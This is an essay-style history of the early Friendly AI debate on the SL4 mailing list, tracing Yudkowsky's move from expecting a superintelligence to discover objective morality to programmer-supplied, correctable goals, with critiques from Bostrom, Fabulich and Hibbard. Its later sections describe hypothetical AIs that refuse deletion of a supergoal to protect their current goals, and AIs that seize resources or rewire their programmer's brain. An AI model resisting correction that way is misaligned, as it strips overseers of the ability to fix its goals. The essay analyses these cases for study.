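# Moral realism, objective morality and collective volition in the early Friendly AI debate

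## Background: the SL4 list and the question of a machine's values

The early Friendly AI debate was about where a superintelligent machine should get its values. It ran from about 1996 to 2005, mostly by email, among a small circle of transhumanists (people who hope to use technology to extend human abilities past their biological limits). Most of them wrote to a mailing list called SL4. Eliezer Yudkowsky was the central figure. He was seventeen when he wrote the first of the relevant essays and twenty-six when the last of the critiques appeared, and he changed his answer twice in between. In the late 1990s he expected a superintelligent machine to discover objective morality, the list's usual phrase for moral truths that hold regardless of what anyone wants. By 2001 he thought that programmers had to give the machine its goals deliberately. In 2004 he proposed that the machine should predict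 what humankind would want if people knew more and had thought for longer, and act on that.

A superintelligence is a mind far more capable than any human at reaching its goals and finding things out. The people on SL4 regarded it as a real prospect. In *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life*, Yudkowsky (1999) told his readers to expect smarter-than-human minds almost certainly within their lifetimes. He reasoned that the first minds improved by technology would be better at improving minds, so they might be around for only months or even days before they created the next step. He put the power of a human brain at about 10^17 operations per second, a hundred million times that of the reader's own computer, and noted that IBM was aiming for 10^15, a hundredth of the brain's figure, by 2005. Operations per second are weak evidence that anyone knows how to write the program, but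 these figures explain why people on the list were in a hurry.

Even if an AI can repeatedly improve itself, that does not settle what the resulting mind will want. People get their wants from evolution and upbringing, but a program has only the goals its makers give it or those it reaches through a process they started. The outcome would depend on those goals, because Yudkowsky did not think designers could rely on controlling the AI. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), he ruled out any solution that depends on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, since it would fail in the long run, and he thought it prudent to assume that nobody could constrain an AI by force.

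A supergoal is a goal that an AI pursues for its own sake, and its other goals, called subgoals, derive their value from it. For example, a machine that runs a city's traffic might have the supergoal of keeping people alive on the roads. It would repair signals because working signals save lives, and it would have no reason to repair them if they stopped doing so. A clever enough machine can work out its subgoals unaided, so the hard question is what its supergoals should be. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: Why would AI want to be friendly?*, complained that after weeks of discussion nobody was bothering to distinguish supergoals from subgoals.

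Yudkowsky used the name "Friendly AI" for an AI built so that its goals are, and stay, good for humanity. He defined the term by conduct, as actions that benefit humans and do not harm them. The definition covered any system advanced enough to make real-world plans, however much more advanced it became. It did not imply that the AI would copy the human instinct for friendship. "Friendliness", capitalized, means the goal content of such an AI, or what it is meant to do, as distinct from how it works inside.

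### Moral truth and moral motives

A year after that document appeared, Yudkowsky (2002) told the list in *Re: QUES: CFAI* that the question behind it was how to make sure "that it doesn't matter who the programmers are", and that readers often mistook this for the question of how to stop AIs from turning on people. One way for the programmers not to matter is for moral questions to have right answers that any competent inquirer would find, and philosophers have long disputed whether they do.

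Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or feels about them. A realist will say that slavery in ancient Athens was wrong even though most free Athenians accepted it, and that it would still have been wrong if the slaves had accepted it too.

Relativists hold that moral claims are true or false only relative to some standard, usually that of a culture or a person. Herodotus tells how the Persian king Darius asked some Greeks, who burned their dead, what it would take for them to eat their fathers' bodies. He then asked some Callatians, who ate their fathers' bodies, what it would take for them to burn them. Both groups were appalled. A relativist would say that each group was right by its own people's standard, and that there is no further fact about which was right independently of any standard.

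A moral nihilist thinks that no moral claim is true. On this view, "stealing is wrong" is like "a witch cursed this cow". In both cases the speaker means it and the sentence makes sense, but nothing exists that would make it true.

The debate often left out the middle position, that a goal might have value to the agent who holds it and to no one else. Dan Fabulich raised it early on, in *Yudkowsky's AI (again)* (1999), in reply to Yudkowsky, who had reasoned as though either some goals have value or all goals have none. "My subjective goals are very real goals," Fabulich wrote. The point matters particularly for machines, because a newly built mind has no culture of its own to supply a standard, so under relativism somebody still has to say whose standard it should use.

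Participants regularly conflated claims about what is true with claims about what a mind does once it knows the truth. Motivational internalism is the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right is thereby moved, at least a little, to do it. Suppose someone agrees that eating meat is wrong but orders the steak. An internalist says that she felt some pull the other way, but her appetite was stronger. An externalist thinks she might have felt no pull at all, and that if she did, it came from a further desire to be decent, which she happens to have.

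Ordinary internalism holds that making a moral judgement brings at least some motivation to act on it. Anyone who hopes that a superintelligence will turn out good by learning what is good needs a stronger claim, that this motivation always outweighs the machine's other motives. Moral realism does not imply even the weaker claim. A machine could conceivably learn all moral truths and store them like any other facts, with no connection to the part of the program that chooses actions. Internalists can reply that such a machine does not really make moral judgements and has only recorded what other people would call right. They may be correct about the word "judgement", but that would not make the machine behave well. A realist who rejects internalism therefore has as much reason as anyone to worry about a superintelligence.

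Yudkowsky had once held something like the strong version. In a later essay, *Could Anything Be Right?*, he recalls being sure that even "a ghost of perfect emptiness", a mind that knew nothing of morality, would see that it ought to think about morality. He later answered that thinking is already a specific computation, so an empty mind would not begin to think and could not reason its way to a first value.

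### SL4 and the people on it

SL4 grew out of the Extropians list, an older and broader transhumanist forum. Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST: Singularitarians*, had already announced one offshoot and passed on complaints about the Extropians, including that they spent too little time on the practical question of what to do now. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, on the reference site Timelines, dates SL4's first email to 6 February 2000. The letters stand for "Shock Level Four". A participant recalls in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* that Yudkowsky argued that most people cannot think coherently about technology too many "shock levels" above what they already know, and started a list for the most shocking material. Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, described it as a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" one, and it was moderated accordingly.

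According to Timelines, Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July 2000, a few months after the list started. Its stated purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The circle used "Singularity" to mean the point at which minds smarter than human take over the work of invention. The institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. Yudkowsky was both the leading figure on the list and the institute's research fellow. He wrote most of the documents that the list discussed, so his critics were usually arguing on terms he had set.

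Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who was chief technology officer of Webmind in 2001, was the critic closest to Yudkowsky. The institute printed his warm praise for *Creating Friendly AI* at the front of the work. The two disagreed early on about how fast an AI would grow more intelligent. In October 2000, Yudkowsky wrote in *Re: 'friendly AI' research* that Goertzel imagined this happening slowly, inside a human economy, and that he hoped to talk Goertzel out of this view. They later disagreed about values too. In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, Goertzel (2004) proposed his own ideal of maximising happiness, growth and choice.

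Bill Hibbard, at the University of Wisconsin, wanted AIs to learn their values from human happiness and unhappiness, and governments to regulate whoever builds them. His *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) is the fullest attack on the institute's position from those years.

Samantha Atkins (not one of the two founders with that surname) argued with Yudkowsky about tactics as well as ideas. When he lost patience with his correspondents in September 2000, she told him that the leader of such a large project had to learn quickly how to motivate people. Hibbard later cited a message of hers and one of Yudkowsky's as examples of what he called contempt for the democratic process.

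Marc Geddes continued to defend moral realism after Yudkowsky had given it up. *Geddes's final hurrah* (2005) was his parting attempt to prove to the list that morality is objective.

Other participants appear in only one argument. One of them, who posted as Metaqualia, defended positions in which the future of humans mattered less, and Goertzel thought those positions worth answering.

### The documents in order

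The dates of Yudkowsky's essays and of the institute's publications come from Timelines, except where another source appears.

- **November 1996.** First version of Yudkowsky's *Staring into the Singularity*.
- **1998.** First version of his *Coding a Transhuman AI*, the design that Fabulich criticised the following March.
- **1999, with an update in 2000.** *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life*.
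- **1 January 2000.** *The Plan to Singularity* and *The Singularitarian Principles*. By September Yudkowsky had marked large parts of the first as obsolete.
- **April to June 2001.** *Creating Friendly AI*. Version 0.9 came out on 18 April as what Yudkowsky called the "open commentary" version, with a request that readers check the list of frequent questions before sending any of their own. Version 1.0 followed on 15 June, a day after the shorter *SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*.
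- **9 May 2003.** Hibbard's critique of the *Guidelines*, which he posted to SL4 and to a second list on AI.
- **17 February 2004.** Goertzel's *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*.
- **May and June 2004.** *Collective Volition*. Yudkowsky announced it in a notice that survives in the Foresight Institute's *Update to Friendly AI theory*. He added, one assumes as a joke, that if he heard no objections before the Singularity he would take the whole human species to have agreed.
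- **5 August 2005.** Geddes's attempted proof.
- **December 2005.** Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, turned to the newer proposal. He thought it an improvement on the *Guidelines*, though one that left several of his earlier complaints unanswered.

### What survives

The list's messages are still public, and for most purposes they are the best evidence because they are dated and show people answering one another. But someone must have changed the web addresses in one copy of the archive after the messages were sent. In that copy, generated in July 2013 according to its footer, Yudkowsky's June 2002 message about the purpose of *Creating Friendly AI* has the address intelligence.org under his name, which the institute began to use only in 2013. An archive from November 2002 preserves the old address under messages from 2000. There is no sign that anyone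 altered the arguments, but where two copies of a message exist, it is worth comparing them.

The essays are harder to date because Yudkowsky kept revising them. The *Frequently Asked Questions* survives in a partial repost from September 2002, on a blog about robots, under the line "Published 1999 and updated 2000". At least one passage, which begins "As of 2000", must come from the update, but readers cannot always tell which version the other passages come from. This matters because Yudkowsky's view of objective morality shifted in 2000. The 2004 proposal exists in a copy that uses a newer name, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, in both the title and the text. Yudkowsky wrote at the start that the information was current as of May 2004 and that he planned to have an unexpected insight in late June. He added in a bracketed update that it took two days.

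Yudkowsky's recollections, written years later, are one party's account, and they are hard on his younger self. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* he describes "Eliezer2001" as fighting a rearguard action against the truth, shifting his beliefs by degrees and never admitting that he had been wrong. He also concedes that "Memory fades", and his messages from the time give a slightly different picture. In *Re: AI safeguards*, Yudkowsky (2000) told a fellow list member that November that he used to be somewhat cavalier about Friendly AI, mostly because he had assumed objective morality by default, and that he had "since gotten over this". That is a fairly plain admission, and it predates 2001. But in June 2002 he was still assuring the list that his design could handle an objective morality if there turned out to be one, so he seems to have kept allowing for that possibility for some time after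 he stopped assuming it.

Hibbard's record of the 2003 quarrel has the same weakness from the other side. His page usefully collects links to the main messages, but it also includes his remark that the debate reminded him of arguing with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s.

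## The argument for letting a superintelligence discover morality

Until about 2000, Yudkowsky thought that the builders of a superintelligence should make it able to find out what is worth doing and then let it act on what it found, rather than choose its values for it. He argued for this in *Coding a Transhuman AI*, in messages to the Extropians list and, for a general audience, in the *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life*. The FAQ opens with the claim that humanity's role in the cosmos is "to become or create our successors".

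The FAQ also addressed what readers should do with their lives. Yudkowsky took "What is the meaning of life?" to mean why anyone should get up in the morning, and set aside what the universe might ultimately be for. A later reader, in *What does Eliezer Yudkowsky think of the meaning of life now?*, sums up his answer as the Singularity. On the list, Yudkowsky called this kind of answer the Interim Meaning of Life, which is what you do if you don't know the External one, which for all anyone knew might be "some kind of exotic knot of energy". An AI could be in the same position, following a provisional or "interim" goal until it finds out what, if anything, is truly worth doing.

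Yudkowsky did not claim to know that an objective morality existed. In January 1999 James Ganong asked him on the list how he could know that it exists if nobody knows what it is. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't know. He assumed only that "some unknown distinction" between choices exists, because without one he could not choose intelligently. The day before, he had told Ganong that if he had known the objective morality, he would not have been building superintelligences to tell him what it was. His argument therefore had to work for someone who doubts whether moral truths exist and has no idea what they would be.

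### From no goals to one goal

In February 1999, Yudkowsky presented this argument to Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the London School of Economics, as a procedure that a program could run. The program starts with no goals. It considers the proposition P, that at least one goal has a nonzero value, and its opposite, that every goal has a value of zero. It has no estimate of P's probability, so it assigns P an unknown probability, *u*, and the opposite 1 − *u*.

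Now the program compares two options, A and B. The difference between their expected values is:

*u* × (value of A if P − value of B if P) + (1 − *u*) × (0 − 0)

The second term is always zero, because if nothing has value then no option is better than another. The first term has the same sign for any *u* above zero. The program can therefore rank its options without working out how probable P is. Yudkowsky said that the program acts as if P were true but does not have to believe it.

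At this point the program knows only that its goal, G, has some value. Suppose it has learned from other problems that thinking about a goal tends to help in reaching it. That rule applies to any goal, so the program has a reason to think about G. Yudkowsky admitted that this case was trivial, but he thought a program with enough general knowledge would find many more such rules.

Getting from thinking about G to building a superintelligence requires two further premises. The first is that a superintelligence is the best means of finding out what has value, and the second is that, having found out, it will choose accordingly. Yudkowsky treated both as claims about the physical world that were very probable but too complicated to justify in an email. The case for building a superintelligence depends mostly on these premises, because the algebra above would be just as sound if there were a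 better way to discover moral truth.

In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) expected AIs to act on interim goals up to some unknown point, beyond which they would know some goal of real value and act on that. If a machine instead became certain that all goals are worthless, its interim goals would collapse and it would fall idle. He rated this as moderately probable but declined to worry about it, since the possibility cancels out of every decision. He was equally calm about what the real goal might be. He asked whether superintelligences would need atoms for anything and whether they would consider humans valuable, and noted that if the answers were yes and no, "we're dead". He wrote that he saw excellent arguments on both sides and that they changed every month.

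### The argument in numbers

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the reasoning, and nobody on the list used them. Suppose the probability that some goals have objective value is 0.1. If they do, building a superintelligence scores 100 and waiting scores 10. If nothing matters, which has a probability of 0.9, both options score 0.

Building then has an expected score of 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 0 = 10, and waiting has 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 1. Building would still score higher if the probability of objective value were one in a thousand (0.1 against 0.01). Philosophers call this dominance, meaning that one option does at least as well as the other in every case and better in at least one. Someone who accepts the table doesn't need to decide whether moral realism is true, which is presumably why the argument appealed to someone who wanted to act quickly.

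But why should building score 100? Bostrom replied the next day that nobody can derive any action from the argument without some knowledge of what the objective values are. If people know nothing about them, then for all they know it is horribly bad that anyone should set out to look for them. In the illustration, an even chance of +100 and −100 would have to replace the 100, which makes building worth 0 and puts waiting ahead. (Total ignorance would wipe out the 10 for waiting as well, and then the argument recommends nothing.)

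Yudkowsky had already answered a similar worry, raised by Alejandro Dubrovsky in December 1998. Nobody could know whether life is good or bad, Yudkowsky (1998) wrote, but it was "unqualifiedly good" for a superintelligence to find out which and act on it. This answer is reasonable for moral truths about how the future should go, but it works less well for truths about how people are permitted to act in bringing that future about. If it is objectively wrong to stake other people's lives without asking them, the builder has already done wrong by the time she switches the machine on, and the machine's confirming this afterwards does little to remedy it.

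Bostrom had also denied that people are so ignorant about morality. He thought that probably everyone on the list knew it was wrong to torture innocent people for a small amount of fun, and that they could write down many such truths. If one of these truths is that the people now alive should get the chance to survive the Singularity, and waiting a year would greatly improve their chances, then it is right to wait.

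Yudkowsky did not grant even the example. He wrote that he did not know such torture was wrong, only that with at least 90% probability it was not right, though he would cheerfully shoot the torturer. He did not mind morally when the Singularity came, provided it came in the next thousand years or so, but he was in a hurry because every year of waiting gave humanity another chance to wipe itself out. This reply about delay is better than it may look, because it makes the gap between 100 and 10 depend partly on a factual question, whether waiting makes it more or less likely that anyone reaches a good outcome.

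Still, given Bostrom's two objections, Yudkowsky's argument works only if he knows enough about morality to be sure that discovering it and acting on it is good, but so little that nothing else he knows could favour caution. It is hard to see what evidence would put anyone in that position.

### Value for particular agents

Bostrom added that an agent is rational if she maximises expected utility, as determined by her present preferences. Someone who would rather play computer games all day than search for objective values is not being irrational, even if the choice is ignoble. Yudkowsky's dilemma did not account for such a person. Her games would have no objective value, so they would fall under "every goal has a value of zero", yet she has perfectly good reasons to prefer one option to another.

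On 24 March 1999, Fabulich objected directly to this gap. He was unsure that *Coding a Transhuman AI* was the right course of action, and his "big problem" was with the interim goal system. It did not allow for goals that have value only to the agent who holds them, which he found philosophically suspect.

Fabulich argued that this third possibility does not also cancel out, so the objection is more than a quibble. If value is relative to agents, there are specific things that he should do and that people together should do, but neither has to agree with what a transhuman AI should do. Two intelligent, rational and moral persons could be in direct conflict and both be correct. He expected that he would probably be correct to disagree with such an AI, and that the AI would win unless he had become some kind of power himself by then. He would therefore be right not to support the project.

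Fabulich gave the list's stock example of an AI that breaks him down for spare parts. The AI may give this result a positive value while he gives it a negative one, and if value is relative to agents, both are correct. He added that anyone who thought this scenario unlikely could imagine plenty of others. He concluded that if meaning is subjective, it is false that people should build an AI whose interim goal is to discover the objective meaning of life. He told Yudkowsky he would "buy" the argument once it took this into account.

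The invented numbers can also cover the possibility that value exists for particular agents. In this example, that possibility has a probability of 0.6, which leaves 0.3 for the possibility that nothing matters. If value does exist for particular agents, building scores −50 and waiting scores 20.

| Possibility | Probability | Build | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some goals have objective value | 0.1 | 100 | 10 |
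| Goals have value only for particular agents | 0.6 | −50 | 20 |
| Nothing has value | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected score | | −20 | 13 |

Building now totals 10 − 30 = −20, and waiting totals 1 + 12 = 13. The last possibility still cancels, as Yudkowsky said it would, but in the new middle row the options differ and their order is reversed. With the probability of objective value held at 0.1, waiting has the higher total whenever the agent-relative possibility has a probability above about 0.13, well below the 0.6 used here. The choice therefore depends on how probable each view of morality is, and the original argument was attractive because it seemed to make estimating those probabilities unnecessary.

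The scores in the middle row depend on who assigns them. The −50 is for a person in Fabulich's position, who expects to lose out. Someone with a terminal illness and high hopes of uploading (copying a mind into a computer) might enter +80 and favour building. There is also no obvious way to convert between units of objective value and units of value to Fabulich. But these complications do not help Yudkowsky, who wanted one conclusion for everybody.

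Yudkowsky might have answered that subjective value does not count. A message in the January thread with Ganong, evidently his, makes a similar argument. The writer says he does not know whether blowing up a K-Mart is actually wrong or only a matter of taste, and that as long as he does not know, the results of assuming an objective answer take priority. He adds that "subjective" means evolution is pulling his strings. But the objective answer takes priority only if subjective values count for nothing, which is the point in dispute.

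The remark about evolution is more interesting because it gives a reason to distrust ordinary wants. In *Singularity of another kind*, Paul Hughes (1998) had already objected to an earlier version of it. He argued that because human logic comes from the same evolved brain as human desires, a supergoal reached by "pure logic" has equally arbitrary origins, and he said he would rather err on the side of preserving his own existence. This objection goes a bit too far, because natural selection tends to reward true beliefs about things such as where a leopard is, but it rewards any want that leads to more descendants, correct or not. Yudkowsky could therefore fairly trust his reasoning more than his appetites, but to call an appetite *mistaken* he would have to assume that there is something for it to be mistaken about.

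### What Yudkowsky answered

Yudkowsky replied within hours that he would not go over it all again, mostly because the old section on interim goals was out of date. He had "decoupled" interim goals from the concept of objective morality, and now held that the system makes no assumption about whether goals are relative to an observer. The AI simply assumes that one option in any choice is "most correct", and he told Fabulich, "you may add 'to the AI' if you wish".

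Yudkowsky had already argued this a month earlier, when he invited Bostrom to suppose that morality is subjective, or flat, and claimed that this made no difference to the design. He said he could write an AI that operates without initial goals, because any system that can reason about its own reasoning and learn from experience will be able to make choices. Such an AI might come to believe in objective morality, subjective morality or even whatever its programmers told it. He added that superintelligences probably would not have goal systems at all.

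This may be right as a point about engineering, but Fabulich had asked why he should want anyone to build the AI, not whether it could make choices without initial goals. Adding "to the AI" gives him even less reason to want it, since the option that is most correct to the AI may be the one in which it dismantles him for parts. Once Yudkowsky's design no longer depended on objective morality, it also lost the reason he had given other people for supporting it.

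Yudkowsky needed an assurance that a superintelligence would reach the same conclusions whatever ideas it began with, and he did believe something of the kind. The next day, in the same thread, he wrote that neither he nor his correspondent would do anything irrevocable without enough superintelligence to have "arrived at the same truth no matter what ideas we started out with". But in the next paragraph he allowed that very advanced minds might be sensitive to their initial conditions. He treated this as a risk to weigh against the risk of an early, half-improved human running amok.

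Another message from that day shows that good intentions could have done little to settle the spare-parts worry. Yudkowsky wrote that no set of experiences would induce him to wipe out humanity to free up its resources, because a fallible mind might think it had found a good reason when it had not. That concern would not apply to a superintelligent version of himself, and he projected that such a version would decide differently given certain facts. He planned the same arrangement for his AI, which would keep its precautions while it was fallible and lose the justification for them once it was not.

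### How a machine would recognise a moral truth

Even if Fabulich was wrong and objective moral truths do exist, the machine still has to recognise them. Yudkowsky had described this difficulty himself in late 1998. The space of choices looked flat to him, with every value equal to zero, and he knew of no experiment that would test the value of a choice. He thought the problem was probably beyond the human mind, so he concluded that it was time to build a better mind.

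Fabulich (1998) asked what reason there was to think that a superintelligence could discover the correct morality. He borrowed a point from Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote about minds and self-reference: nobody can jump entirely out of a system by rational means, because rules for breaking the rules are only more rules. Fabulich argued that a superintelligence would have to judge any new rules by the ones it already had, which might lead it away from the correct morality. He also asked why it would not just follow its own interests, in the broad sense in which Mother Teresa was also following hers.

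Suppose the program produces a candidate moral truth, such as "pain is bad whoever feels it". Some test in the program has to accept or reject it. If the programmers wrote the test, they have already decided, perhaps without noticing, which moralities can pass. If the program worked out the test itself, it must have used an earlier test to select it, and the same question arises about that one. The regress has to end in something the program did not choose, and in a machine this will be something its makers put there or allowed to develop. Yudkowsky's later answer to the "ghost of perfect emptiness", that thinking is already a specific computation, makes the same point more briefly.

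A realist can reply that general reasoning supplies the test. Nobody has to build the theorems of number theory into a child. Children learn to reason, and those who go on to study number theory all reach the same theorems. The realist sees no reason why morality should be different. On this view, a sufficiently intelligent mind would look for principles that are consistent, explain a lot and avoid arbitrary exceptions, and it would converge on the true ones.

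General reasoning can help choose between moralities. It would count against one in which suffering matters except in left-handed people, because nothing explains the exception. It is less useful for choosing between "suffering is bad" and "suffering is good", because both are simple and someone could build a consistent system on either. A physicist who gets the sign of a force wrong will see things fly apart that should have come together. Yudkowsky had said that there are no such perceptions in morality.

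One way out is for the machine to perceive value through its own feelings. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky named the felt quality of pleasure as the most plausible candidate for a goal with objective value. A mind that felt pain might learn directly that pain is bad rather than good, just as it learns what red looks like. But this would not by itself show that other people's pain is bad too. The builders would also have to give the machine the right feelings, so they would again be making choices on its behalf.

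Another version of the reply holds that morality is part of rationality itself. *David Chalmers' "The Singularity"*, a forum summary of the philosopher's paper, attributes this view to Kant and contrasts it with Hume's view that values are independent of intelligence. If Kant was right, people would have less control over a superintelligent machine's values, but the more rational the machine was, the better its values would be. This is the only version that would stop the regress where the realist wants it to stop, since any mind able to reason would already have the test. But it needs a derivation from the rules of reasoning to moral conclusions, one that a mind with no moral leanings would have to accept. Philosophers have been trying to produce one since the eighteenth century without convincing each other, and Yudkowsky did not offer one in these exchanges.

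The regress does not show that machines are incapable of moral knowledge, since a machine also needs an unlearned rule for weighing evidence in physics and can still learn physics. But a bad rule in physics leads to failed predictions, which can help the machine correct it, while a bad test for moral truth might produce no failures that the machine could detect. The machine would then act on its mistaken conclusions with complete confidence. So even a convinced moral realist should care a good deal about what the programmers put in at the start, although the plan was supposed to make that unnecessary.

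### Whether it would act on what it found

The last premise was that a superintelligence would pursue the moral truth once it had found it. Yudkowsky conceded to Bostrom that there would be "a REAL problem" if superintelligences were not bound by morality, and that he saw no way to find out whether they were except by trying.

Bostrom thought the problem quite likely. He pointed out that very intelligent humans can be very wicked, and he saw no reason why that should become impossible above some threshold of intelligence. He accepted that a sufficiently intelligent mind should be able to recognise good and bad, but thought it might not be moved by them. He therefore argued that its builders should give it strong moral drives, preferably attached to a moral system that sets great value on human survival.

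Yudkowsky (1998) quoted this on 6 December and called it "exactly the wrong answer". He asked whether anyone really knew all the consequences of placing a large value on human survival. An AI with too rigid a definition of "human" might keep people alive for billions of years, forbid them to alter their own minds even to relieve boredom, and leave them screaming. Errors in a built-in value would either cancel out or build up as the machine grew more intelligent, and he expected that if they built up, the result could be worse than extinction. He put the chance that coercing an AI could lead to "paradise" at 1%. When Bostrom said that people would want to make sure the machines were kind to them anyway, Yudkowsky answered that it would be immoral to do so.

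Yudkowsky's warning about rigid definitions is a good one, and he still held it after he changed his mind. But it also applies to his own plan, because programmers might specify a test for moral truth badly, and an error there could build up in the same way. The next day, Bostrom (1998) suggested a middle course in which a superintelligence would figure out whatever moral system people have, even if it is only implicit in how they use words like "good", and understand how they meant it to apply to particular cases. The programmers would only have to define what the machine should figure out. This is closer to what Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 than to anything he believed in 1998.

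He supported the premise by arguing that goals without a rational basis do not last. In *Singularity Analysis* he claimed that truths are more stable than lies in a mind that keeps rewriting itself, and that moral questions are questions of truth. An arbitrary goal, he argued, has to survive every change of architecture, and if it disappears at any stage it will not return, because nothing else in the system supports it. He gave an 85% chance that there is some point past which the rational goals are certain to win, at least for AIs that humans could design. He considered it wishful thinking to expect to go on enjoying chocolate after the Singularity.

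The weak point is the step from beliefs to goals. An intelligent mind tends to drop a false belief because evidence and its other beliefs contradict it. A liking for chocolate is not false, so more knowledge does not refute it, and a mind that likes chocolate has a reason to keep that liking when it rewrites itself, since otherwise there will be less chocolate. This is close to what philosophers later called the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Yudkowsky pointed to intelligent people who replace the goals evolution gave them with their own, but they seem to do so for the sake of other things they care about, which evolution also helped shape.

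The design also contains a goal, whatever Yudkowsky called it. An AI that always takes the option it judges "most correct" has a disposition to do what is correct, and somebody has to program that disposition. Without it, the AI could complete the P-or-not-P calculation and not act on the answer.

In February 1999 Bostrom proposed giving superintelligences respect for human rights as a fundamental value, while leaving them free to think about morality and to alter their own motivations once they were intelligent enough. If an objective morality exists, they should discover it and change their values to match. This would do no harm if Yudkowsky's premises were right, and it might save everybody if they were wrong. Yudkowsky said he would be happy with the proposal as a rational outcome of the debate, but happier to get the same result by giving the AI suitable knowledge. He thought an order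 like "make humans happy" would lead the AI to form its own slightly different version of the goal, and that the conflict between the two might drive it insane. He preferred that programmers protect goals by explaining them rather than by writing special code.

### How Yudkowsky gave the view up

Yudkowsky still held this view in September 1999. In *Dreams of Transcendence*, he wrote that he wanted to serve the ultimate good (Yudkowsky, 1999). He hoped this good would turn out to be endless growth for every human being, but he kept that hope separate from his goal of serving it. That December, in a message whose signature linked to the FAQ, he told the list that the purpose of AI is to create something substantially smarter than a human. He said that nobody really knew what would come after that, but that it was probably better than waiting for human minds to blow themselves up.

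By November 2000 Yudkowsky had dropped the assumption of objective morality, and in *Creating Friendly AI* he treated Friendliness as goal content that programmers supply and can later correct. He did not withdraw the older FAQ, although he had stopped following its central advice. In January 2002 he referred a newcomer with questions about the purpose of life to it, describing it as "a bit obsolete" in light of the later work but still a good place to start.

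In a June 2002 message to SL4, Yudkowsky answered someone who had asked why he based Friendliness on volition, roughly what people would choose if they made no relevant mistakes. He explained that he used to have a more informal model, a morality based on appreciating life, truth and joy. The question was whether that appreciation is universal or something about which individuals may legitimately disagree. It seemed to him that, without an objective morality, they may. In 1999 he had told people to act as if objective value existed, because the alternative could not affect any choice, but by 2002 he was designing for the case in which it did not exist.

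In 2008, Yudkowsky recalled that right actions had once seemed to him to have an indescribable rightness, which was a fact like any other. He had not thought that a human could unravel the mystery, so he had not tried. By his account, this began to change in 2000, when he asked, as a precaution, what a superintelligence should do if life turned out to be meaningless. He had a ready answer, that if nothing is right then it isn't right to respect people's preferences either. But he came to find this too convenient, and he began to work out how to give an AI decent goals in that case. Having a fallback made it easier for him to doubt the main plan. *My Naturalistic Awakening* attributes the end of this process to a new picture of intelligence, as something that steers events towards particular outcomes and contains no separate mind that could review its program and object.

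Both the recollections and the messages show that the change was gradual. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that he used to adopt an attitude of scientific modesty while in effect staking everything on a single possibility. The old messages support this. In them he repeatedly says that he has no idea what the objective morality is or whether there is one, yet he recommends the same irreversible action every time.

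Yudkowsky's later account differs from his 1998 statements over how confident he was. Looking back, he described his younger self as believing that any superintelligence would automatically do what is right. In 1998 he put the probability of something like that at 85% and admitted to Bostrom that he could not check it. The later account makes the error simpler than it was, perhaps because it is easier to draw a lesson from a simple error. His memory is also the account's only source for why he changed his mind. The messages of 2000 and 2002 record the change, but they do not explain in detail what was wrong with the old argument or mention his new view of intelligence.

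Yudkowsky's precaution of 2000 was also not new. To plan for a world without objective value, he had to accept that what people want still matters there, which was the objection Fabulich had raised in March 1999. His remedy was to give the AI decent goals from the start that could be revised if a moral truth turned up. Bostrom had suggested something very similar to him in February 1999.

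## Friendliness as goal content that can be corrected

By 2001 Yudkowsky no longer expected a machine to discover its purpose unaided, but he also expected programmers to make mistakes in writing one down. So in *Creating Friendly AI* he proposed that programmers give the AI its supergoals, and that the AI treat these as an uncertain approximation of what they meant. If the AI later had reason to think they had expressed a supergoal badly, it would change that supergoal and count the change as an improvement.

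Yudkowsky wrote that an ideal Friendly AI would do the Friendly thing even if all of its programmers were wrong about what that was. If a later researcher wrote *Creating Friendlier AI*, with a different underlying philosophy that turned out to be the right one, the AI should be able to recognize this and redesign itself to match.

### Why a machine would resist correction

A machine readily drops a subgoal that turns out not to serve its supergoal. Supergoals are harder to correct, because the machine has no further goal to judge them by. Yudkowsky imagined an AI with three supergoals whose programmer wants to delete the third. The AI predicts that its future self will work for all three of its current goals if it refuses, but only two if it allows the deletion. It therefore refuses, even if it has no survival instinct and no dislike of its programmer.

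He also wrote a comic dialogue in which a programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and the AI starts turning the universe into copies of him. The programmer protests that this isn't what he meant by love, but the AI can't see how revising its goals would help it make more copies. In the next version, the programmer has patched the design, and the AI concludes that its real supergoal is his satisfaction with its goal system. It offers to rewire his brain for maximum satisfaction and to convert whole galaxies into similarly satisfied brains.

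### External reference semantics

Yudkowsky's first remedy was external reference semantics, under which supergoals are probabilistic hypotheses about something outside the AI. "Friendliness" refers to that external thing, and the AI's current description of it is only its best so far.

He distinguished external reference semantics from two simpler designs. An AI that pursues whatever is stored under its concept of Friendliness can succeed by replacing the stored content with something easier to achieve. An AI that pursues a fixed description has no reason to do this, but it will resist any correction to the description. An AI with external reference semantics pursues what the description refers to, so it has a reason to accept corrections and no reason to fake them.

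One of Yudkowsky's examples can show how this works. He imagined a planet where the side of the road people drive on is a violent political issue. The Dexters favour the right and the Sinisters the left, but both ultimately want fewer accidents because they value human life. He used the example to argue that the Friendly choice can depend on a factual test. To extend his story, suppose that a Sinister programmer gives a traffic AI the supergoal "cars should drive on the left", and that driving on the right would in fact kill fewer people.

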